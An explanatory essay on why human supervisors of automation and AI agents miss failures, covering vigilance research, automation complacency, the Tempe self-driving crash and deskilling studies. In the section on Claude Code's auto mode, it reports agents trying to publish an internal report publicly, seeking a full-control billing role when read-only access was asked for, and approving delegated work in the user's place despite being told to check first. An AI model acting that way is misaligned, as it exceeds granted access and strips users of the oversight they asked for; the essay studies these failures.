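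A 2026 conference poster by Skinner, Cook and colleagues, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reached the same conclusion with another task. Some evidence points the other way. *Interactions between Endogenous and Exogenous Attention during Vigilance* (MacLean, Aichele and colleagues, 2009), for example, describes the decrement as a loss of sensitivity when the signal is hard to make out. But the recent work favours caution and lapses as the usual causes, and McCarley and colleagues found no loss of sensitivity even with such signals.

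### Why do people get worse?

Resource theories hold that watching is hard work because the watcher has to keep making difficult judgements without a rest, which uses up her limited mental capacity faster than she can restore it. Hemmerich and colleagues, in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, cite experiments in which more demanding tasks produced steeper declines, and evidence that lack of sleep made the effect worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* adds that performance falls more when people hold both locations and words in memory than when they hold only one or the other.

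Underload theories propose nearly the opposite, that people start responding automatically and their minds wander because watching is so dull. These theories explain why Mackworth's participants improved as soon as the telephone rang. A phone call takes attention, so it is hard to see how it could have restored a depleted supply.

Researchers can test the two theories against each other by changing how much people have to do. Adding a second task should steepen the decline if the work exhausts people, while taking tasks away should steepen it if boredom is the cause. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* cites studies that support each prediction. In the paper's own experiment, a weak electric current applied to the scalp reduced the decline only when people had a lot to do. So the decline under heavy demands may have a different cause from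 the decline in a dull task.

Motivation also counts against a simple resource theory. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, summarise two new studies, by Drody and colleagues and by Schwartzman and colleagues. When people were more motivated or interested, their minds wandered less and their performance fell less over time. Someone who had run out of a mental resource shouldn't recover it because the task became more interesting. A defender of the theory could reply that motivated people draw on reserves they would otherwise save, but unless the theory explains when people use their reserves, it can fit any result.

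A third explanation treats the decline as a sensible response to rare signals. People may start a watch expecting more signals than there are. As they learn how rare signals are, they demand more evidence before reporting one. In 1978 Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this idea. Participants at first reported more signals than the task contained, then reduced their reports towards the true number.

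Training experiments also suggest that expectations matter. People who first practised with frequent signals later detected more signals than people who had practised with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in the later test. Expectations would also explain the timing Teichner found, since people would stop becoming more cautious once they had learned how rare the signals were. However, they don't explain lapses, because a person who has only become more cautious should still report an obvious signal.

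Neither Klein and Feltmate nor Lupiáñez and colleagues expect a single explanation to account for the decline. The results of McCarley and colleagues fit a combination of learned expectations and mindless responding, and they cast doubt on the idea that depletion is the main cause.

The difference between these matters in practice to someone supervising an agent. A supervisor whose mind has wandered can miss an agent deleting a whole folder. A supervisor who has become cautious would notice the deletion, but when she sees an odd change to a pricing rule, she may assume the agent had a reason and let it continue.

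### Rare signals are hard to catch even in a short watch

The same theory predicts that people will miss rare signals without any long watch at all. Suppose a watcher wants to make as few mistakes as possible and treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm. If p is the proportion of events that are signals, her best criterion is:

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d'

The watcher from the earlier example starts her shift with a d' of 2.68. If half of all events are signals, her best criterion is zero, and she misses 9% of the signals. If only 1% are signals, her best criterion is 1.71, and she misses about 65% of them, even though nothing is wrong with her eyesight or concentration.

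The strict criterion is reasonable given these goals, though it can look like carelessness. Among 1,000 events with 10 signals, it catches three or four signals and raises about one false alarm. If she had kept her criterion at zero, she would have caught nine signals but raised about 89 false alarms.

The result depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a signal is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, her best criterion drops to about 0.60 and she misses only 23% of signals. An agent's user may get this balance wrong because she bears the consequences of a false alarm immediately, when she interrupts the agent and finds nothing wrong, but she may not discover a miss for weeks, and it may harm somebody else instead.

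Real people show the same tendency, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search one cluttered image after another for a target object, a task comparable to screening luggage or reading medical scans. People missed a much larger share of the targets when few of the images contained one, even though each search took only a short time. One likely reason is that people who seldom find anything give up each search sooner. They can then miss a target without ever having looked at it, which the formula above doesn't allow for.

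In a 1969 vigilance experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people rows of six disks, one row every two seconds, and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. These target rows made up between 2% and 36% of the total, depending on the condition. When targets were more common, people reported a higher share of them but also made more false alarms. Over time, people became more reluctant to report targets, especially when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other rows did not decline.

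The low-prevalence effect therefore applies to more kinds of supervision than the vigilance decrement does. It could affect a programmer even during a short review of an agent's pull request. If the last 50 pull requests were fine, she has good reason to expect this one to be fine too, and she may stop looking before she reaches a bad line. It could also affect someone answering permission prompts, almost all of which are harmless. The effect would get worse as agents improved, because their errors would become rarer.

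### Is the decline a product of the laboratory?

In a 2013 article, *In search of vigilance*, the psychologist Peter Hancock argued that researchers partly create the vigilance decrement themselves. He called it iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. Experimenters make people watch a dull display that they didn't choose and have little reason to care about, then measure how badly they do it. On this view, the decline reflects the imposed task more than a limit on human attention.

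Klein and Feltmate's history partly supports the complaint. They acknowledge that much of this research has a "degree of unreality". Researchers need people to make false alarms to calculate d' reliably, so some changed their tasks to produce more. Jerison recalled being advised to do this and objecting, because real watchers make very few false alarms and a test that forced more might no longer measure sustained attention. The findings on motivation and interest also fit Hancock's argument, because they show the decline depends on how much people care about the task.

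But the laboratory setting cannot fully explain the decline, because the radar operators were missing submarines before Mackworth built his clock, and they cared a great deal about finding them. Attention also seems to decline in some other species. Jumping spiders respond less over time, much as people do, and caffeine reduces the decline. Dolphins, however, kept detecting tones for 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with half the brain at a time.

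Hancock could accept the radar evidence, since somebody designed the radar operator's job too. His argument is then that if the job causes the decline, designers should change the job instead of blaming the watcher. That is a good argument against asking people to watch dull displays, but it gives no reason to expect them to do it well.

Studies of more realistic work also show a decline, though sometimes in a different form. In an experiment published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 52 people monitored a simulated air traffic display for two hours. The display always showed 16 aircraft, and ten times in each half-hour the letters and numbers beside one of them changed. People took longer to notice these changes as the session went on, which the report attributed to a general fall in alertness.

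Automated driving is a closer parallel to supervising an agent, because the machine does the task while the person watches for trouble. In a 2018 simulator study, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton asked people to monitor the road for hazards while the car drove itself. As the drive went on, participants detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they did detect. Nobody was in danger, which may have made participants less careful than real drivers. Hazards also came more often than on most real roads, which probably made the task easier.

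Slower responses would matter to someone following a coding agent's log, since the agent may edit a file before she reacts. Following a log could be easier than the tasks in these experiments, because the user usually cares about the result and can scroll back if she loses track, which nobody could do with Mackworth's clock. It could also be harder. Mackworth's participants knew to wait for a double jump, and a driver can recognise a hazard on the road, but someone supervising an agent has to recognise a mistake that nobody has described to her, in text that may look reasonable. The user also has to compare each step with what she asked for, which is a little like remembering how loud a tone is supposed to be.

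## Are the hardest cases left to the people least prepared for them?

A supervisor can be fully alert and still be poorly equipped to help. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who then get worse at handling it. Either effect could occur without the other. Automation changes which cases reach a person, mostly as a matter of arithmetic. Only experiments can show whether it also changes how well the person handles them.

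### What happens when the easy cases go

In an invented example, an insurance clerk decides 1,000 claims a month. She gets 1% of the 950 routine claims wrong and 20% of the 50 hard ones. Her company then buys a machine that decides the routine claims, gets 0.5% of them wrong, and passes the hard ones to her.

| | Mistakes on 950 routine claims | Mistakes on 50 hard claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
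| The clerk decides everything | 9.5 | 10 | 19.5 |
| The machine takes the routine claims | 4.75 | 10 | 14.75 |
| The same, but the clerk now gets 30% of hard claims wrong | 4.75 | 15 | 19.75 |

If the clerk is as good at hard claims as she was before, using the machine results in nearly five fewer mistakes a month. If working with it has made her worse at them, the gain disappears once she gets 29.5% wrong. Even if the machine never made a mistake on a routine claim, that break-even point would rise only to 39%.

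In either case, the clerk's error rate rises from just under 2% to at least 20% because she now sees only hard claims. A manager who looked at that rate alone might conclude that the machine had made her careless. Accident reports can lead readers to the same mistake, because a string of failed takeovers shows that people receive hard cases, not that automation made them less capable.

She could also improve, because deciding 50 claims instead of 1,000 gives her far more time for each. If her error rate on hard claims fell to 10%, the total would be 9.75.

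The example assumes that the machine identifies the 50 hard claims and passes them all on. If it kept ten of them and got half of those wrong, the total would be 17.75 even if the clerk worked to her old standard. The agent in the shop made a similar mistake when it deleted the rule about sale goods without asking. The example also assumes that the claims the machine can't handle are the ones the clerk finds hard, but the machine might fail to read a smudged form that would take her five seconds.

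### Why people stop checking a steady machine

Many systems don't alert the person supervising them when they fail, so she has to notice the failure herself. Whether she does depends on how closely she is checking. The best-known experiments on this are by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, who gave people a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants manually kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks, while an automatic system monitored four gauges for malfunctions.

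Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, described a version with 24 adults and 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes. When the automation caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press a key.

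For half the participants, the automation caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute period, 14 of 16 for some and nine of 16 for others. For the other half, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

Both groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. After that, people whose automation varied in reliability caught more of its failures, soon over 80%. The detection rate stayed low among people whose automation had constant reliability, with no significant difference between automation that caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions and automation that caught nine. People therefore paid little attention even to a machine that consistently missed seven in every 16. The researchers suggested that people form an opinion of a machine early on and stop revising it if nothing changes.

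*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in total. After about 20 minutes, how well people caught failures differed between constant and changing automation. When watching the gauges was their only task, however, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the automation was constant.

People in these experiments were busy and took attention away from the task that seemed to need it least, so their complacency was different from the vigilance decrement. The researchers had told them to concentrate on the other two tasks, which makes that choice look fairly sensible, but had also warned them that the automation would miss some malfunctions. Both groups got the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the difference between them.

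In the 1992 version, the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The people who had worked with constant automation started detecting more malfunctions but never caught up with the others, although both groups had been equally good at the task when they practised it by hand.

Someone who runs an agent while answering email is in much the same position as these participants. An agent's reliability depends on the task, so it probably varies more than the constant automation's did, and these results suggest that the variation should help. But it can only help users who see the agent's mistakes. The participants could see every malfunction the automation missed if they looked at the gauge, whereas when an agent's defect has no visible sign, the user still thinks the agent is consistently right.

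### Taking over after a failure

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who were monitoring a task recover from a failure more slowly or less well than people who were doing it themselves. Endsley and Kiris studied this in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), using a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, helped people make decisions and then failed.

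People who had less situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept over the decisions. Lapses of attention and poorer feedback from the system were among the possible causes, but Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely was a shift from active to passive thinking. A person has to compare the alternatives to plan a route, but can accept a recommended route without knowing what the alternatives were.

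Staying alert may not solve the problem, because a user could read every line of an agent's log and still understand the project less well than if she had made the decisions herself. However, the harm that Endsley and Kiris reported was slower decisions, which matter less to a user whose agent has stopped than to a pilot.

Taking over doesn't always go badly. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 18 people alternated between ten minutes of doing all three flight tasks by hand and ten minutes with one task automated. Small deviations occurred while a task was automated, and people later reported noticing only a quarter to a half of them. Yet when they took the task back, they did it about as well as before.

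That experiment had only six people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The tasks were also easy to resume, because the screen showed everything participants needed, and they could pump fuel without knowing what had happened to it earlier. An agent's user often needs the history, because her next step may depend on why the agent changed a file an hour ago.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

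The lumberjack effect is the idea that a higher degree of automation improves results while the machine works but makes them worse when it fails. The name comes from the saying that taller trees fall harder. Researchers say a system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later steps in a task or leaves people less say in any one step. In a hospital, for example, the steps might be drawing attention to abnormal symptoms, working out a diagnosis, recommending a treatment, and giving the drug through a pump.

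The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, most of whom had worked on it, summarised and defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Few of the studies reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings. For each study, the researchers ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and then by how well people did with them, counting only statistically significant differences. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

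The average tau was +0.51 for performance while the automation worked, −0.34 for performance by hand after it broke down, and −0.29 for situation awareness. All three figures support the lumberjack effect, but only nine studies measured performance after a breakdown, and in five of them it got worse with more automation. Rankings also don't show how much worse performance got, so nobody could tell from them whether the clerk's error rate would rise from 20% to 21% or to 30%.

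The effect seemed much stronger in studies that compared systems that help people understand a situation with systems that also choose what to do. In six such studies, tau was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after a breakdown. This would fit well with Endsley and Kiris's finding, since people who no longer choose actions have less reason to think about the situation. But only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers carried out both, so more experiments are needed before treating the −0.90 as a general rule.

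If the rule is right, it is bad news for people who supervise agents. An agent gathers information, analyses it, chooses an action and carries it out, which puts it at the most automated end of the scale.

### The power plant studies

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 studies. Jamieson and Skraaning argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the results might hold for tasks a student can learn in a few hours but not for complex work. They looked separately at the other four studies, whose participants included air traffic controllers, airline pilots and military personnel. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, had measured performance after a breakdown, and it did not show that more automation made performance worse.

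Jamieson and Skraaning, whose own research was in nuclear power, reanalysed four studies from plant simulators in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In a 2009 study, the automation took a reactor from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

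In a study from 1998, Jamieson and Skraaning ran into trouble with the idea of a degree of automation itself. Experts had sorted six realistic scenarios into more and less automated ones. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from records of what the automatic devices had done, they could get almost any order, depending on whether they counted the actions, added up their durations, or combined the two.

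The other two studies, both from 2002, tested computerised procedures, which guide operators through the steps of a task and can carry out some of them. In one, more automation made routine work more efficient and had no effect on how people coped with failures. But most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the system.

The other experiment, which used licensed crews, had the more surprising result. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* that the crews' situation awareness rose as the procedures became more automated. Automation had no visible effect on their workload or on how they handled failures.

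Wickens and colleagues replied that this experiment was not a proper test. Their best objection is that the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the aid itself stops working or gives wrong advice. In the simulator, a valve in the plant failed to close, but the computerised procedures kept working. A working aid can help the crew deal with a broken valve, so there is no reason to expect a better aid to make them worse at it.

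They also objected to the awareness measure, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment had no measure of routine performance for comparison, and with only eight crews in each condition, it might have missed a real difference. Operators did report more out-of-the-loop difficulties when the procedures were more automated, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated some of these objections, pointing out that other experiments in the same laboratory had used similar methods and found the effects they were looking for, and that the awareness measure had responded to changes in the scenarios.

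The dispute is now about what should count as an automation failure. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson used several airline accidents to show how complicated real failures are, and later answered commentaries on that argument.

The objection about the valve seems right, so we can learn little from the power plant experiment about aids that fail. But the objection doesn't fill the gap that Jamieson and Skraaning identified. Nobody in this exchange could point to a good set of studies in which experienced professionals lost a highly automated aid and had to carry on without it.

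Supervising an AI agent looks more like the laboratory studies than the power plant in two respects. First, the failure is in the aid itself, as when a coding agent deletes the wrong rule. Second, the user usually works alone and has had no training for such a failure, whereas a licensed plant crew practises in a simulator. But a user who has worked on the same program for years knows far more about it than a student in a laboratory study knows about a task she learned that morning.

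### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, just before 10 p.m., a modified Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Uber relied on an employee in the driver's seat to step in if the system did something wrong. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

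The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, according to the investigators' account reported in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, and Smart Cities Dive reported that the system kept changing its label for her. *Blind Spot*, a reconstruction of the last seconds, explains that the system started tracking her afresh each time the label changed, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

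At 1.5 seconds before the impact, she was partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around her, having classified her as a stationary object. Moments later it detected a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan. By 1.2 seconds before the impact it had detected an emergency, but Uber's developers had disabled its emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically. Uber also disabled Volvo's automatic braking whenever the computer was driving. The car was travelling at 40 miles an hour and began to slow gradually.

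About a second later, roughly 0.2 seconds before impact, the system alerted the driver. A car travelling at 40 miles an hour covers less than four metres in that time, so she had time only to grab the wheel.

The operator had been looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. According to Fortune (2019), she was watching a video. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system. She had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes, well under the half-hour that Bainbridge gave as the limit for watching something on which very little happens.

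The company had also made her job harder. Fortune reported that less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, while other companies such as Cruise used two. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

An attentive driver would have had several seconds to see the woman walking a bicycle across the lit road and would probably have braked, but the driver in the car wasn't watching. She was a hard case only for the machine, which had not been designed to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. So one of the assumptions in the clerk's example fails here, and that should have favoured Uber's arrangement, because the machine left the driver a problem that almost any driver could have solved.

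Her driving skill hardly mattered, because she didn't know what was on the road in front of her and couldn't learn it from an alert in a fifth of a second. The crash doesn't prove that automation made her look away, since people also watch their phones in cars they steer themselves. But in an ordinary car, staying in the lane and responding to traffic keep drawing a driver's attention back to the road, and in this car the computer did both.

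### When an agent hands control back

A coding agent can give its supervisor much more time than this. In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model checks actions in the user's place and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that after a block the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

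A user might start a long task, turn to other work and see no prompts for an hour. Then the agent stops and needs an answer, probably about work that the check has just blocked. She is now in the same situation as the clerk, because the prompts she no longer sees were mostly routine.

Two incidents inside Anthropic illustrate the kind of action that auto mode blocks, although neither led to a full return to manual approval. In one, the agent could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, someone had asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full control over the account. The user could judge the first at a glance because she knows the report is internal, but to judge the second she has to know what the role allows. As in Tempe, some of the cases left to people are easy for a person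 who is looking.

Before she answers, she has to find out what led to the request. Three blocks in a row may all come from one obstacle, such as the failed upload, and a few minutes with the log might explain them. Twenty blocks scattered over a long session could have many causes.

The user should also be much more suspicious of blocked actions than of ordinary prompts. In an invented example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the check blocks nine of those ten along with 50 harmless ones. About one in seven blocked actions is then harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of all actions. A user who has the sensitivity of the watcher in the earlier examples (a d' of 2.68) and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad would miss about 89% of the harmful blocked actions if she kept the criterion that was best for ordinary prompts. With the best criterion for blocked actions,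 she would miss about 24%.

It is uncertain whether people make that adjustment. The return to manual approval might help, as the telephone call helped Mackworth's participants, because it is unusual and suggests something is wrong. But in this example 50 of the 59 blocked actions were harmless, so a user who looked into them would mostly find that the check had been too strict. After a few of these, she might approve the next blocked action without looking.

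She would also get little practice. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, only about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a block, so returns to manual approval must be rarer than that. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, so some of the most consequential decisions go to people who now make few others.

Anthropic reported several tests of auto mode but no measurements of how well people decide after this handover. Its study of 1,053 testers placed a dangerous command among a run of ordinary prompts, so it did not test the handover. To do that, researchers would have to let an agent work unattended for an hour, ask its user about a blocked action, and compare her answer with that of someone who had been approving actions all along.

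On-call software engineers have long faced a similar problem. In Reed's *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, an incident manager describes what happens when a failing system pages an engineer. By the time she arrives, automatic tools have often tried to fix the fault or have hidden it, for instance by adding more computers to handle a sudden load. She has to work out what the tools did as well as what originally went wrong. This is a practitioner's account, not a measurement, but it matches Bainbridge's description of an operator who takes over without knowing the state of the plant.

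Reed also describes a case that should have reached a person but didn't. A user asked Claude to change some text in a program, but to check with them first. Claude gave the job to a second agent, then approved the finished work in the user's place and told the agent to go ahead.

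## Does supervising a machine erode the skill needed to step in?

The insurance clerk whose error rate on hard claims rose from 20% to 30% was an invented example. Studies of whether real people lose ability like this are hard to compare, because "losing a skill" can mean several things with different causes.

A practised skill can decay through disuse. To show this, researchers would have to test people without the machine before and after a long period of supervising it, and compare them with similar people who had kept doing the work themselves. Without that comparison group, they could not tell whether scores fell because of decay, a change in the work or a harder test.

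A beginner may never acquire a skill if a machine always does the task. To measure this effect, researchers have to assign beginners at random to learn with or without the machine, then test all of them without it. Testing a beginner before and after she uses the machine would show little, because she had no skill at the start.

People may also still have the skill but not use it, because they trust the machine. Their performance should then recover soon after the machine is switched off. The driver in Tempe presumably knew how to brake for a pedestrian. In the 1992 flight simulation, people who had worked with constant automation caught more malfunctions once it was turned off, so they had probably not been using all of their ability.

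Deskilling is losing a skill or never learning it, while automation complacency is not using a skill because one trusts the machine. The difference matters because more training won't help someone who can already do the task but isn't paying attention.

### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots learn to fly by hand and then spend years supervising computers that fly for them, so if supervising makes skills decay, theirs should have decayed. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, with 73% of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a stored route and does most of the navigation.

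The pilots could still steer by hand. They flew some stretches on autopilot, some by hand while following a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), and some by hand without it. Only two of the 16 said they even sometimes practised with all of these aids off. Yet during the approach to the airport, there was no statistically significant link between automation and errors. The pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 15% of cases without the aids and 8% on autopilot.

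The pilots did much worse at navigation. When Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, nearly all of them could still tune in a radio beacon and fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how the older equipment worked. But three then descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot finished without an error. The serious mistakes happened when pilots failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

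The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then introduced three faults. The pilots said something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases. But when one altimeter lagged, only 11 of the 16 pilots compared it with another altimeter, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times.

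These pilots therefore noticed faults easily but had trouble understanding and correcting them. This is a concern for anyone supervising an AI agent, because that job also depends on keeping track of a process and diagnosing its faults.

The experiment doesn't prove that automation caused the trouble, because nobody had tested these pilots before they started using it. Some of the tasks may have been hard for any pilot, especially the airspeed fault, which left no correct airspeed reading in the cockpit.

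Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that includes the missing baseline. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, had them stop flying for four months, and then tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. Those pilots weren't flying at all, whereas an airline pilot still watches the computer navigate and is supposed to check its work. Cognitive skills therefore seem likely to decay, but it is unclear how much they decay in people who supervise.

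Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots who habitually stop following the flight while supervising the computer lose the skill needed to step in, while those who follow along may keep it. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating, and 5% of the time when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. But distraction causes mistakes at the time however skilled the pilot is, so some of the errors could have come from inattention rather than lost skill.

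### Doctors who get used to an AI aid

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, small growths that sometimes turn into cancer. AI detection aids mark suspected polyps on the screen. The doctor still carries out the examination, so these aids aren't agents, but researchers can use them to measure how an expert's skill changes when a machine does part of the work.

The recent argument about deskilling in medicine started with a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they looked back at the records of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI aid with those done without it in the three months after.

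Before the aid arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

According to the review, seasonal variation, a longer-term trend or a change in the patients could also explain the fall. For example, if the later patients were less likely to have adenomas, the doctors would have found fewer even if they looked just as carefully. The fall remained after a statistical adjustment, but an adjustment can't remove differences nobody recorded. A comparison group of doctors who never received the aid would have shown whether detection was falling anyway.

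If the fall was real, three months seems a short time for an expert to forget how to recognise a polyp, especially since these doctors were still doing colonoscopies. They may instead have got used to the aid pointing out polyps, and searched the screen less even when it was off. An earlier study by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used such an aid. Such a habit should fade once the aid is gone.

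Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after their use of an AI aid. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in the 5,013 examinations.

| | Before the aid | With the aid | After the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
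| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues suggested that Budzyń's doctors may have had a problem that goes away some time after the aid is removed. That would fit a habit better than a decay in skill.

Their own trial is weaker evidence against deskilling than its size suggests. The experienced doctors did no better with the aid than without it, so they may have paid it little attention, and a doctor who ignores a tool is unlikely to become dependent on it. For the inexperienced doctors, more than a year passed between the first and last periods, and improvement from ordinary practice in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The trial compared the same doctors over time, so it shares the main weakness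 of the Polish study.

Other studies are more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that detection without AI did not decline over the three years after doctors began using an aid, though the doctors may also have improved with time. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that trainees who learned with an aid later did better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

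The evidence so far doesn't show that an AI aid permanently damages an expert's skill. A temporary loss could still do harm, because someone who has to take over from a failed machine must do so at once, without the few weeks of practice that would restore the skill.

### Programmers who never learn the skill

The pilots and most of these doctors were already skilled, but in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning a new skill. They did the work through a research programme at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution.

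Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. Using the assistant had not made them significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for it.

The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. This fits what happened during the tasks, where the typical programmer without AI had to fix three errors, while the typical programmer with AI ran into only one and so had fewer mistakes to learn from. The gap on these questions is probably the experiment's most worrying result for supervision, because reviewing an agent's code requires diagnosing errors. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned the comparison between types of question in advance, so it needs repeating.

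They also watched screen recordings and sorted the programmers who had AI by how they used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
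| Asked for code and used it as the answer | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

People who tried to understand the code learned much more than people who only wanted it to work, even when the assistant had written all of it. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Someone curious about how a library works will probably ask more questions and learn more, so the table doesn't show that asking questions would have helped the others as much.

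The participants also had little reason to learn, because Shen and Tamkin paid them a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. A programmer who expects to use a library for years might study it more carefully, though perhaps not under a deadline.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) helps show whether people forget what they learn with AI or never learn it. Students who had AI averaged 0.89 out of 1 on the programming task, compared with 0.69 for students without it. But on a quiz about the work straight afterwards, the students with AI scored 0.41 and those without scored 0.53. Two days later both groups' scores had barely changed, at 0.39 and 0.52, so the students with AI had learned less in the first place.

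Using AI can sometimes help people learn. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool put in less effort but improved more than people who practised alone. In a second experiment, people who could only look at an AI-written letter did as well as those who used the tool. The benefit apparently came from seeing a good example. A supervisor could learn from an agent's work in the same way, but only if she reads it.

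### What people learn when an agent does the work

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less of the user. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues came close to testing this in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026). They asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game based on tic-tac-toe. Half had an agent that edited their code directly, and they could accept or reject its edits. The other half had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

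The students with the agent built more accurate games and finished sooner. They then answered questions about their own code while able to see only short extracts of it.

| Type of question | With the agent | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
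| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

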